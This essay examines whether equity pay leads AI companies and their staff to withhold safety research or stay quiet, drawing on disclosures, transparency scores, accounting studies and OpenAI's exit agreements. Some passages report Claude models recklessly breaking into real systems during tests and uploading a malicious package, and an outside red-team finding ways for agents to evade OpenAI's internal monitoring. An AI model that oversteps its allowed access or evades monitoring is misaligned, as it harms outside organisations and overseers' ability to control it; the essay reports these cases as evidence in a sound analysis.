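A prominent Anthropic employee said in late 2023 that the company's policy was to publish safety research even when this hurt it commercially, although it didn't publish everything. A senior researcher there said more recently that staff were "generally very free to publish things" but weighed the benefit against the effort. These accounts are the recollections and impressions of a handful of people, and current employees may be inclined to defend their companies. The accounts don't show how much research the companies have withheld or how important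 it was.

The most ordinary reason for not publishing is effort. Turning an internal result into a good paper takes time, and a team trying to make a model safe before launch may have none to spare. The essay's author thinks such reasons probably account for most unpublished safety research. Geneticists who refused to share data also cited effort most often, whether or not they had a commercial interest.

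Some results are dangerous to publish. Instructions for bypassing a model's safeguards could help criminals, and a technique for understanding how models work might also help developers make them more capable. A few researchers worry that models trained on papers about AI misbehavior will learn to imitate it. A university or a government institute would have to consider these hazards too.

Companies may also want to protect their reputations. A paper about an unsolved problem could alarm customers and draw regulators' attention. Even a paper about a solution can be awkward if the company has decided the solution costs too much to use, because readers will ask why the company hasn't adopted it.

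The last reason is competitive advantage. A technique that stops a model from cheating on its tasks makes the model more useful as well as safer, so a company may not want its rivals to have it. The company may also expect stricter laws and hope to be the first able to comply. The essay cites a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues that found this attitude in the self-driving car industry. Interviewees regarded safety knowledge as a competitive edge, and one called data "the new gold".

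Owning shares gives a researcher a stake in the company's reputation and competitive position, but no extra reason to avoid the effort of writing a paper or to worry that criminals will use it. Her managers would want to protect the company's reputation and position anyway, so equity would make the most difference if she would otherwise have argued with them. With $10 million in shares, for example, she might accept the first refusal to publish an embarrassing result that she might have fought for months to publish on a salary alone. That influence would not show up in a count of papers, and none of the staff quoted in the essay mentioned equity.

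### Bad news before a listing

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The last disclosure came ten weeks before the company's shares began trading. If equity made companies hide bad news, Anthropic should have been especially secretive in the months before its listing, when its founders and staff were about to find out what their shares were worth.

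Anthropic described the incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide their actions, but concluded that they had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly.

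That is damaging for a company to publish about its main product just before it sells shares. But the incidents would have been difficult to keep secret, because the models had entered other organisations' systems and the package was in a public repository. UK government testers had also reported a separate incident involving Claude. As in the earlier example of the researcher and the regulator, disclosure costs a shareholder much less if the news is likely to come out anyway.

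Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and *The Indian Express* in September. Meta and Google employees had much less of their wealth tied to AI than Anthropic employees did. All three companies admitted to similar incidents within a few weeks of each other, so these cases don't suggest that concentrated equity made Anthropic more secretive.

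Anthropic's prospectus also contained warnings. The company's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI is speeding up AI research. In an amended filing on 10 November, nine days before the listing, Anthropic said it had reached that threshold. It said it based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen in current ones.

A warning in a prospectus is weaker evidence of candour than a voluntary report, because American law lets investors sue a company that leaves out an important fact. Describing a risk helps protect the company from such claims. Still, the listing that made Anthropic's staff rich also gave the company a legal reason to disclose risks to the public. OpenAI, which had postponed its own listing, did not have to publish a prospectus.

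OpenAI nevertheless let outsiders test the system it used to monitor AI agents working inside the company. A researcher from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and another from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent three weeks on the test. They found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitoring. They also found that, when the test began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. METR published the findings in October 2026 in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*.

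By the end of October, OpenAI said it was monitoring every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. The public learned about that gap along with a remedy, which fits the former policy researcher's remark that OpenAI found it easier to publish problems that had solutions. The report is good evidence that a company whose staff hold large stakes will sometimes accept public criticism, but it is weaker evidence that such a company will disclose problems it doesn't know how to fix.

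IBTimes UK's *'Most Published Science Is Fake,' Says Michael Burry* (2026) reported that Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, had accused OpenAI and Anthropic of using fears about AI to build hype before possible stock market listings. If he is right, some warnings raise the value of a company's shares, and equity would give staff a financial reason to publish them.

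His argument fits some disclosures better than others. A report that a model can break into companies' computers may impress investors with the model's abilities. It is harder to see how Anthropic gained from admitting that the test was set up incorrectly, or OpenAI from the news that it had left training runs unmonitored. Disclosures that make a company look careless are better evidence that equity pay hasn't kept it quiet than disclosures that make its product look powerful.

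Anthropic's treatment of another METR report is harder to interpret. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published two weeks before the listing, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying its publication could accelerate other developers.

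People who think AI is advancing dangerously fast and people who want Anthropic to stay ahead of other developers both have a reason to keep such evidence from those developers, and they would redact much the same passages. The redacted version would also have pleased shareholders, because investors could read that the company's progress had doubled in speed while competitors could not see how. Only someone who had read the redacted evidence could judge how much of it was dangerous and how much was only commercially valuable.

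METR also said that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. Anthropic may have misjudged how quickly its research was speeding up. A wish to support the share price does not obviously explain the understatement, since faster progress might have pleased investors even as it worried regulators.

### Equity against the other explanations

OpenAI's history offers a rough test of whether limits on publication followed equity pay. In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. In February 2019 it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model, citing possible misuse. It was then still a non-profit with no shares of its own to give its staff.

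OpenAI created a profit-making arm the following month and began giving employees a form of equity. Yet in 2020 it published the size of its next model, GPT-3, and a good deal about the training data. It stopped releasing such details with GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. So OpenAI withheld some research before it paid employees in equity, and it continued to publish important details for some time afterwards. Equity could still have mattered more as it became more valuable, but in early 2023 the company was worth less than a tenth of the $500 billion it reached in October 2025.

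Industry's share of conference papers also began to fall before most of the growth in AI equity and before ChatGPT, so the race that followed ChatGPT can't have started the decline. The share may have fallen partly because universities were producing more papers.

Equity and competition should also lead companies to hide different things. Competition is mainly a reason to hide methods, while equity gives ordinary staff a much stronger reason to hide bad news than to hide methods. If publishing a training method helped rivals enough to take $1 billion off Anthropic's value of $1.76 trillion, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose about $5,700, and a founder with 237 million shares about $13 million. If a safety scandal lowered the share price by 2.8%, the same employee would lose $280,000.

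The transparency index makes it possible to compare the two at companies whose staff hold different kinds of stock.

| Company | What staff shares depended on in 2025 | Total score, out of 100 | Change since 2024 | Computing power, out of 9 | Risks, out of 5 | Safeguards, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI | 46 | −5 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| OpenAI | AI | 35 | −14 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| xAI | AI and social media | 14 | First scored in 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
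| Google | Mostly advertising | 41 | −6 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Meta | Mostly advertising | 31 | −29 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Alibaba | Mostly online retail | 26 | First scored in 2025 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| IBM | Software and business services | 95 | Rose | 9 | 5 | 4 |

Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed nothing that counted about the computing power behind their models, but they disclosed more than Google or Meta about risks and safeguards. One would expect this pattern if competition were the main cause of secrecy. If concentrated equity were the main cause, Anthropic and OpenAI should have been more reluctant than Google and Meta to discuss risks.

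This comparison provides only limited evidence. It covers few companies, and a difference of two points out of five could result from the wording of one document. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI safety before they had any shares in the company, so it might have disclosed even more if it had paid them in cash. xAI's staff also had much of their wealth in AI, yet the company disclosed nothing about risks or safeguards that counted in the index. Above all, the index measures whether companies publish risk tests, not whether they publish the worst results.

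Meta, Alibaba and IBM all pay staff partly in stock and still released the weights of the models in the table, so equity doesn't prevent a company from giving a model away. What the company sells seems to matter more. Meta makes its money from advertising, Alibaba can rent out the computers that run its models, and IBM sells services to businesses, so none of them depends on charging for access to a model. IBM also had less to protect, since it put the total cost of its model at about $10 million.

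The nearest example of a developer without shareholders is a public consortium in Switzerland. Mozilla reports that the consortium trained a model on public supercomputers and released the weights, the data and the training code. That is much more than the big companies disclose, but the consortium also had no investors to repay and no need to beat OpenAI. Any of these differences could explain its openness.

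A better comparison would need a frontier company that competes for customers but pays its researchers only in cash, and none exists. Outsiders can't link individual researchers' equity to the papers they submit, or see which papers internal reviewers reject. With those records, they could check whether reviewers with larger stakes were more likely to block unflattering results, and whether they were also more likely to block useful methods.

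Some changes in ownership could still provide evidence. When SpaceX took over xAI in February 2026, the wealth of xAI's staff became less dependent on AI. If concentrated equity had been discouraging xAI from disclosing risks, the company should have become more open afterwards, although any increase in openness after SpaceX's listing four months later could also reflect new legal duties to disclose. Researchers could also compare what Anthropic publishes about safety before and after each stage of its lock-up expires, provided they account for the timing of new models.

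## Stock options and whistleblowing in public companies

Listed companies in other industries have longer records of employee equity and whistleblowing than AI companies. In the United States, they publish figures on the stock options they grant. When shareholders sue over false financial statements, the lawsuits and press coverage often show whether an employee exposed the problem. Accounting researchers have used these records to test whether options keep ordinary employees quiet.

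### Option grants while the accounts were false

Call, Kedia and Rajgopal's *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (2016) starts from 784 class-action lawsuits in which shareholders accused companies of misreporting their finances. The suits date from 1996 to 2011 and involve 663 companies. According to a Columbia Business School announcement, *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (AthensCEO, 2016), the control group was every company in ExecuComp, a database of executive pay, that faced no such allegation.

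The researchers studied options for rank-and-file employees, meaning everyone below the top executives. Companies that misreport usually inflate profits to push up the share price, so employees with options gain while the misreporting lasts. Cydney Posner, writing for the American law firm Cooley, gives the average grants.

| Companies | Period | Options granted, as a percentage of the company's shares |
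|---|---|---|
| Sued companies | Before the alleged misreporting | 2.17% |
| Sued companies | From its start until its discovery | 2.49% |
| Sued companies | After it became public | 1.67% |
| Control group | Comparison figure | 1.62% |
| Sued companies with a whistleblower | During the alleged misreporting | 1.37% |
| Sued companies without one | During the alleged misreporting | 2.44% |

The sued companies granted about 54% more stock options than the control group during the alleged misreporting. They also granted roughly 14% more than they themselves had earlier, a figure that *Researchers Find Companies Issue More Stock Options When They’re Committing Fraud* (Morris, 2017) mistakenly gives as the gap with the control group.

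The last two rows bear most directly on whistleblowing. Companies that no employee reported to a regulator or the press granted 78% more options than companies where somebody did. Their employees also held more options in total, covering 6.14% of the shares compared with 3.47%. (The overall average of 2.49% is higher than both figures in the last two rows, which could not happen in a single sample averaged in a single way. The whistleblowing comparison must therefore use a different set of companies or a different weighting.)

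Call and colleagues thought the pattern was consistent with managers using options to discourage whistleblowing. One of the researchers told *The Wall Street Journal*, "Companies compensate you for not speaking up."

### Buying silence or saving cash

A company with false accounts might also grant more options because they are a cheap way to pay people. Suppose its shares trade at $80, and its executives know that honest accounts would bring the price down to $50. An employee who trusts the accounts might give up $15,000 of salary for options with an exercise price of $80. The executives expect those options to end up worthless, so the company has saved $15,000.

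The two explanations make opposite assumptions about what employees know. Options can buy silence only from employees who know or suspect that the accounts are false. But options are a cheap substitute for salary only if employees don't know, because those who do have reason to doubt what the options are worth. Options typically vest over several years and will pay off only if the falsehood goes undetected that long.

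Richard Sloan, an accounting professor, argued in a published discussion of the paper that its evidence was "largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects". He wanted further research to rule out other explanations, including the overvaluation just described and the possibility that companies short of cash may be more likely both to make their finances look better than they are and to pay in options. Call and colleagues had also described their evidence as circumstantial, because they could not observe why any employee spoke up or kept quiet.

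Sloan's objection is strongest against the comparison with the control group. The sued companies were already granting 2.17% before the alleged misreporting began, so 0.55 of the 0.87 percentage points separating them from the control group predated it, and only 0.32 points appeared with it. The later drop to 1.67% fits both explanations, since exposure ends both the need for silence and the inflation of the share price.

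However, an inflated share price would not automatically raise these percentages. A company that granted the same dollar value of options every year would need fewer of them at $80 a share than at $50. Overvaluation can explain the increase only if executives chose to replace cash with options.

The comparison between sued companies with and without whistleblowers is better evidence that stock options keep employees silent. All of these companies were accused of misreporting, and a wish to save cash does not explain why those with whistleblowers granted fewer options. But Morris notes that whistleblowers came forward at only about 10% of the companies, so the finding depends on some 65 to 80 cases.

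Those companies may also have differed in size or industry. A large company has more people who might report it, and large companies often grant options over a smaller percentage of their shares. Many whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf over health care or defence contracts, and companies in those industries tend to grant fewer options than software companies. Either difference could produce a gap in the averages even if stock options had no effect on any employee's decision to report.

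The sample also leaves out companies whose fraud was never discovered, so the study understates the effect of options if they keep some frauds hidden. It counts only reports that reached outsiders, so it doesn't distinguish an employee who warned her finance director without result from one who said nothing.

Call and colleagues could not observe vesting either, so their results do not separate the fear of a falling share price from the fear of forfeiting options. In the Columbia announcement, Rajgopal blamed employees' silence during the Wells Fargo scandal on fear of losing their jobs, which would affect even employees without options.

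### What an accusation does to the share price

Two of the three researchers had already measured how much shareholders lose when an employee goes public, in a 2010 paper by Robert Bowen, Andrew Call and Shivaram Rajgopal. Share prices fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market over five days, which is the figure used in the earlier examples. The average fall was 7.3% for allegations of earnings management, which means making profits look better than they are.

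These figures can be used to check whether options on the scale Call and colleagues found could give employees much financial reason to stay silent. If a company is worth $1 billion and its 2,000 employees hold options on 6.14% of its shares, the average employee has options on about $31,000 of stock. At 3.47%, she has options on about $17,000. An option cannot lose more dollars than the underlying share, so a 7.3% fall in the share price would cost her at most about $2,200 in the first case and $1,300 in the second.

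A difference of less than $1,000 seems unlikely to persuade many people to hide a fraud. But the people who know about false accounts often work in finance and may hold far more than the average employee. Their losses may also continue after the first five days, because lawsuits and corrected accounts can follow. If the shares eventually halved, the average employee could lose up to $15,000 in the first case and $9,000 in the second. These figures still support Sloan's doubts about ordinary staff, and suggest that any effect should be strongest among a few well-paid people close to the misreporting.

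### Flattering the profits without breaking the law

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and file equity compensation and earnings management*, asked whether ordinary employees' options also matter at companies not accused of fraud. Using 9,508 company-years between 2004 and 2016, they compared each company with itself in other years and adjusted for executives' incentives and for changes that affected all companies in a given year.

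When rank-and-file employees held more options, their companies did more earnings management. The increase came from real business decisions rather than accounting judgements. Some companies gave customers unusually generous credit, which brings sales forward. Others made more goods than they could sell. If a factory has $10 million of fixed costs and makes 100,000 units, each unit carries $100 of those costs. If it makes 125,000, each carries $80. A company that sells 100,000 units either way reports $2 million more profit in the second case, even though it has 25,000 unsold units.

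Ordinary employees have more say over credit terms and production than over accounting policy, so their own options plausibly influenced decisions about credit and production. But Holderness and colleagues could not tell whether employees or executives had made those decisions. Managers who grant more options may also set more aggressive targets, and employees may have been responding to the targets rather than to their options.

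The link was stronger at companies with fewer employees, where each person has more effect on the share price and colleagues can watch one another more closely. It was weaker at companies whose boards were more independent. Both results are consistent with options changing behaviour.

They also tested Sloan's two alternatives on their own data. A shortage of cash seemed to affect how many options companies granted, but they found very little evidence for overvaluation, and neither explained the link with earnings management. This makes the silence explanation somewhat more credible, but it doesn't settle the argument about Call and colleagues' companies, where false accounts could have inflated share prices much more than at an ordinary company.

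*How Rank and File Equity Compensation Affects Earnings Management*, the three researchers' 2019 summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, cautions that the harm may be smaller than the benefit of the extra effort that options encourage. It recommends closer scrutiny of financial reports at companies that give ordinary staff a lot of equity, but does not argue for giving them less.

### Experiments on vesting and rewards

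Company records cannot show what the same employee would have done with different pay. Experiments come closer to showing this because researchers can assign pay terms at random.

*The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions* (Rose, Brink and Norman, 2018) compared restricted stock with stock that managers could sell freely. Restricted stock could make managers more likely to report when a large reward for whistleblowing was available, but could make whistleblowing systems less effective when there was no large reward.

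A manager who can sell her shares freely can report misconduct, stay silent, or sell before the news comes out. A manager with restricted stock has to bear the fall in price, which gives her a reason to keep quiet unless a reward would cover her loss. American law already offers a reward for reporting some financial violations, worth 10% to 30% of the penalties the authorities collect. It took effect only in August 2011, so it could have influenced few of the cases that Call and colleagues studied.

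*How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*, a working paper by Scheetz, Wall and Wilson, tests whether vesting and the share price matter in combination. Its 211 participants, mostly managers and executives, had experience of stock options. Each read about a department manager who discovers that the head of her division is recording everyday expenses as long-term assets, which spreads the cost over several years and inflates this year's profit. The manager receives about 80% of her pay in options.

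The first quarter of the options became exercisable the next day for some participants and in four years for others. The share price was always $30, but the exercise price was either $20, which made the options valuable, or $40, which meant exercising them would lose money. Participants then rated how likely they would be to report the fraud through an anonymous company hotline, from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 7 (extremely likely).

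| First options exercisable | Exercise price $20 | Exercise price $40 |
|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow | 6.04 | 5.45 |
| In four years | 5.49 | 5.80 |

People with valuable options about to vest gave the highest average for reporting fraud, although a simple theory of bought silence would predict the lowest. Scheetz and colleagues explained the pattern with a psychological theory about distance. In their account, people whose valuable options vest tomorrow can see clearly what they stand to lose if the fraud goes on, while people with nothing immediate at stake can think about principles. People in the two mixed cases are less sure.

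A more cynical explanation is that someone whose options vest tomorrow can exercise them, sell the shares and then report. Of the participants with early vesting, 65% said they would sell on discovering the fraud, and most knew that this would be insider trading. The earlier calculation about the researcher with $16 million in unvested shares also implied that she should wait for more to vest before speaking. People one day from vesting lose almost nothing by waiting, so a high score among them is compatible with that calculation.

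The data may not support either explanation. The researchers used one-sided tests, which count only differences in the direction they predicted. By the usual two-sided standard, none of the four differences between neighbouring groups in the table is statistically significant. Vesting, exercise price and their combination together explained less than 2% of the variation in answers. The combined effect looks stronger in the researchers' preferred analysis, but that analysis adjusts for a measure of participants' desire to look good, which the researchers calculated partly from the participants' answers about reporting, so it is not an independent check.

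They also surveyed 216 people whose scenario gave them no options. This group averaged 5.85, compared with 5.69 for everyone in the options experiment, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Scheetz and colleagues took this as support for Sloan's view that options alone do not reduce whistleblowing. This support is weak because the two groups differed in age and sex, and 57% of the comparison group had held stock options at some point.

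A published follow-up, *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* (2022), found that longer vesting periods tended to increase whistleblowing in public companies, while shorter ones tended to increase it in private companies. If that held for AI researchers, the same four-year grant would discourage reporting at OpenAI while it remains private and encourage it at Anthropic after its listing. Such a specific prediction would need much more evidence than one study, but the result is another reason to doubt that equity has a single effect on speaking up.

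### Saying and doing

In every group in the options experiment, the average participant thought it likely that she would report. At the companies Call and colleagues studied, a whistleblower came forward in about one case in ten. The two figures are not directly comparable, because sending an anonymous message to a hotline is easier than complaining to a regulator, and many employees of a dishonest company never learn of the fraud. But people also overestimate how willing they would be to report wrongdoing.

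In a 2012 experiment, Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange asked students to recruit others for a study and describe it as exciting, although the students had learned that it could be traumatic. The students could report the request to an ethics committee by filling in a form and putting it in a box. About 9% did so. When the researchers described the situation to other students, nearly 65% predicted that they would report it.

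In *Whistleblowing Paradigms*, a review of research methods, Fischer and Gollwitzer (2023) argue that intending to blow the whistle and doing it are separate things to study. They cite a meta-analysis showing that what predicts one does not necessarily predict the other. *Bridging the Chasm Between Intentions and Behaviors* describes a "deep chasm" between the two among employees who might report problems internally.

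A scenario can still show whether a change in pay terms affects what people think they would do. If everyone exaggerates their willingness to report by the same amount, the differences between groups stay the same. But people with valuable options might exaggerate more, because they have more to be ashamed of if they stay silent. Participants also lose no money by saying they would report, which is a serious weakness in a study of financial incentives.

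Experiments with real payments could help. Fischer and Gollwitzer describe a game by Butler and colleagues (2020) in which a manager can break the law to earn money for everyone in the organisation at the public's expense. If a member blows the whistle, both that member and the manager lose money. This game is closer than an accounting scenario to the position of an employee who holds shares in a company that endangers outsiders. Researchers could add shares to the game and vary their vesting dates.

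### From false accounts to dangerous models

The studies of public companies deal with accounts that are false or flattering. A researcher at an AI company is more likely to worry about a lawful decision whose danger her colleagues dispute, such as launching a model after too little testing. Some differences between the two settings strengthen equity as a reason to stay silent, and others weaken it.

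Exposing accounting fraud directly hurts the share price because it tells investors that the company earned less than they thought. A warning about an AI model may leave this year's profits unchanged, and may even impress some investors. Employees with equity should therefore be less afraid of a falling share price in most AI cases, unless the warning threatens to stop a launch or bring in a regulator. They may still fear forfeiting their equity, because a company can dismiss someone whose warning had no effect on its shares.

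A company can also often fix a hazard before launch without telling outsiders, while correcting false accounts usually means admitting that earlier ones were wrong. This should make employees with equity more willing to internally report a safety problem than a fraud. Call and colleagues' results provide little evidence about internal safety reports.

An accountant who helps to hide a fraud may face prosecution, which gives her a reason to speak up regardless of her options. A researcher who keeps quiet about a lawful but risky launch usually faces no such threat. She is also unlikely to qualify for a reward, so she is more like the managers in Rose and colleagues' experiment who had restricted stock and no large reward. Anthropic staff whose vested shares are still under the lock-up also resemble those managers, since they can't sell before bad news comes out.

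Disagreement about the danger probably also makes equity more influential. A researcher can interpret a worrying test result in several ways, which leaves more room for motivated reasoning than the question of whether an invoice is fake. In the meta-analysis that Fischer and Gollwitzer cite, people were more likely to blow the whistle when the wrongdoing was more serious, so a lower estimate of the danger could be enough to keep the researcher quiet.

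The effect of equity also depends on who is harmed. Accounting fraud hurts shareholders, among others, so an employee who expects to keep her shares for years has some reason to stop it before it grows. An AI researcher's shares give her no such reason to protect outsiders whose losses don't affect the share price. Her conscience may give her a stronger reason, since people who would not risk their jobs over misstated profits might risk them to prevent deaths. That would weaken the effect of equity, especially among researchers who joined a company because they cared about safety.

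The largest difference is the size of employees' stakes. Anthropic's outstanding options cover about a tenth of its shares, compared with the 6.14% that employees held at the sued companies without whistleblowers. The gap is much wider in dollars. A 2.8% fall in the share price would cost the average employee at the $1 billion company in the example at most about $860, while someone with $10 million of Anthropic stock would lose $280,000. Larger stakes should make silence more tempting, but perhaps not in proportion, because people who have already sold millions of dollars' worth of shares can better afford the loss.

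## Speaking up at AI companies: contracts, vesting and resignations

Until May 2024, a researcher who left OpenAI could lose her vested equity if she did not give up the right to criticise the company. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, obtained and published the exit papers that set out these terms.

### How OpenAI's exit agreements worked

OpenAI gave its employees units in a holding company, which vested over time as shares do. An employee who resigned then went through these steps:

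1. OpenAI sent her a set of exit documents. They included a general release, in which she gave up legal claims against the company, and a non-disparagement agreement with no end date.
2. The agreement also banned her from telling anyone that it existed.
3. A letter told her that she had to sign the release within 60 days to keep her vested units. In two cases that Piper reviewed, the documents expired after only seven days.
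4. If she refused to sign, or signed and later criticised the company, OpenAI could cancel the units.

Most departing OpenAI employees signed the exit documents. When one employee asked for an extra week to study them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another, who asked for two more weeks, was told that not signing "could impact your equity".

One former employee refused the first agreement and went to a lawyer. OpenAI then stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him that he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still have owned the units, but he might have had to wait for a stock market listing to sell them.

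The holding company's founding documents gave OpenAI even wider powers. It could reduce a dismissed employee's vested units to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion" and decide who took part in each tender offer.

Altman apologised the day after Piper's first article, saying that he had not known about the threat to vested equity and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. Piper then published founding documents that Altman had signed in April 2023. Fortune (2025) reported that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who by then worked for Anthropic, later told a court that Altman had lied to employees about how much he knew. Altman's signature doesn't prove that he had read every clause, but the clauses put the same pressure on departing employees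 whether or not he knew about them.

Under ordinary vesting, the equity an employee could lose by speaking up shrinks every month. But OpenAI's exit terms kept vested equity at risk indefinitely, so a former employee could lose her units for something she said ten years after leaving. In the earlier example of the researcher with $40 million in equity, also putting her vested shares at risk more than doubled her expected loss from speaking up.

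Companies can also buy silence without equity, and many offer departing staff extra severance pay in return for a promise not to criticise the company. Anthropic's standard severance agreements contained non-disparagement terms until June 2024. Someone on a $600,000 salary who turned down three months' severance would lose $150,000, whereas an OpenAI leaver could lose millions in pay she had already earned. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta relied on an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, from promoting her book about the company.

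### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting the future of AI. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety, and he refused to sign the exit agreement. After simeon_c, a user of the online forum LessWrong, suggested rewarding him for this, another user asked how much he had given up. Kokotajlo replied that the equity was probably "about 85% of my family's net worth at least".

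AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by a non-profit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, reports that news outlets valued Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million. If those figures are right, his family expected to have no more than about $350,000 left without it. A researcher with $40 million, including $16 million in unvested shares, could forfeit all of those shares and still have $24 million, so the dollar amount is a poor guide to how much a forfeiture hurts.

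Kokotajlo said he wanted to be able to criticise OpenAI in future, though he wasn't sure yet what he would say. By refusing to sign, he kept the right to give his opinion of the company, but he still had to respect the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined.

Piper's first article appeared on 17 May, and OpenAI contacted him within three hours. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the following week the company told former staff it had not cancelled any vested units and would not. Kokotajlo had been prepared to lose the money, but that promise let him keep it.

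Few others took the same risk. AIWI cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed the agreements. Refusing to sign would have become harder if OpenAI had kept the terms, because the company's value rose from about $80 billion in May 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025. If Kokotajlo's units had risen in proportion, a $1.7 million stake would have grown to about $10.6 million.

### What OpenAI gave up and what it kept

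OpenAI removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers. It also released former staff from the clauses they had signed, except where the company had also promised not to criticise them.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that former employees had historically been able to sell their equity at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company didn't expect this to change. But OpenAI did not promise that every former employee could sell. Piper wanted a firm commitment not to exclude anyone for refusing to sign a document or for criticising the company.

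The release is a rough test of how much criticism the agreements had suppressed. If fear of losing vested equity had kept hundreds of people quiet, some of them should have spoken up once OpenAI lifted the threat. Seven former employees signed an open letter less than two weeks later, and twelve filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2025.

Those numbers are small compared with 500, but many of the 500 may have had no complaint. The confidentiality terms also still applied, and anyone hoping to sell in a tender offer still depended on the company's goodwill. The press was unusually interested in OpenAI in May and June 2024, which could have encouraged critics to come forward even without the release.

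### An open letter and a complaint

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* came out on 4 June 2024 with 13 signatories from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It argued that ordinary whistleblower protections are inadequate because they cover illegal activity, while many AI risks are not yet regulated.

The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks or punishing it by "hindering any vested economic benefit". That wording would bar companies from blocking share sales as well as from cancelling shares. The signatories also asked for a culture of open criticism and an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent body. If those routes failed, they wanted protection for staff who published confidential information about risks.

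Four of the five signatories who still worked for one of the two companies withheld their names, compared with two of the eight former employees. Anonymity wouldn't protect signatories' shares if the letter lowered the value of the company, but it would prevent the company from identifying and dismissing them. This suggests that current staff feared dismissal more than a fall in the value of their equity. Dismissed employees would have lost their salaries and perhaps their careers as well as any unvested equity, so the letter doesn't show how much of that fear came from the equity.

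Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* complained that the group had called OpenAI reckless without offering many details. Confidentiality agreements could explain this, or the group may have had nothing specific to report.

In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers asked the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements, according to Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers urge SEC to probe alleged restrictive NDAs* (2024). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they alleged that staff could face penalties for raising concerns with federal regulators and had to waive their right to whistleblower compensation. OpenAI said it had never tried to stop staff from going to regulators. The SEC has not said publicly whether it acted on the complaint.

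If the allegation about compensation was right, the agreements removed one of the few payments that could offset a loss on equity. The experiment by Rose and colleagues suggests that such rewards matter to people with restricted stock.

### What contracts and policies provide now

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in July 2024 that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its severance agreements since 1 June. He said Anthropic would not enforce the old terms and that people who had signed them were free to say so.

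Anthropic later put a similar promise into its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that Anthropic was the only one of twelve companies to do this. It said it would not impose non-disparagement obligations on job candidates, current employees or former employees in a way that could discourage them from "publicly raising safety concerns". Anthropic could still ban other kinds of criticism, and the promise doesn't release anyone from confidentiality. The company can also revise the framework with its board's approval.

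The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, scores companies on whether they have said publicly that confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent whistleblowing about safety. AIWI gives the scores as of January 2026.

| Company | Score, out of 10 | Published reporting policy | Who controls the sale of vested shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10 | Only for suspected breaches of its safety framework | The employee, once the lock-up ends |
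| OpenAI | 7 | Full policy | OpenAI, through tender offers |
| Google | 7 | No full policy | The employee |
| Meta | 0 | No full policy | The employee |
| xAI | 0 | No full policy, but a promise of protection in its safety framework | The employee, after any lock-up from SpaceX's listing |

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers serious risks to society as well as breaches of the law. It allows anonymous reports and says the company does not tolerate retaliation. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) judges it the most comprehensive such policy at any frontier company. But AIWI's case study of Kokotajlo warns that the protection against retaliation may be voluntary rather than legally binding.

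Anthropic published its policy in December 2025. AIWI (2025) noted that it doesn't cover all violations of law, or misconduct unrelated to the safety framework. A researcher who thinks the framework itself permits something dangerous would have nothing to report under the policy, though she could go to her manager or speak publicly.

Of these companies, OpenAI has the most power to block share sales, because it is still private. A ban on retaliation should stop it from shutting a critic out of a tender offer, but a written guarantee that all former employees can sell would be clearer. Anthropic lost most of this power when it listed. After the lock-up ends, a former employee can sell on the stock market, whatever she has said about the company.

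Unsold equity can worry former employees even without a threat. One former OpenAI researcher told Fortune (2026) that he was "stressing about what's going to happen" to his vested equity, which made up a huge proportion of his net worth. The equity didn't stop him from discussing the AI companies' business problems with a journalist, but he wasn't exposing a safety hazard.

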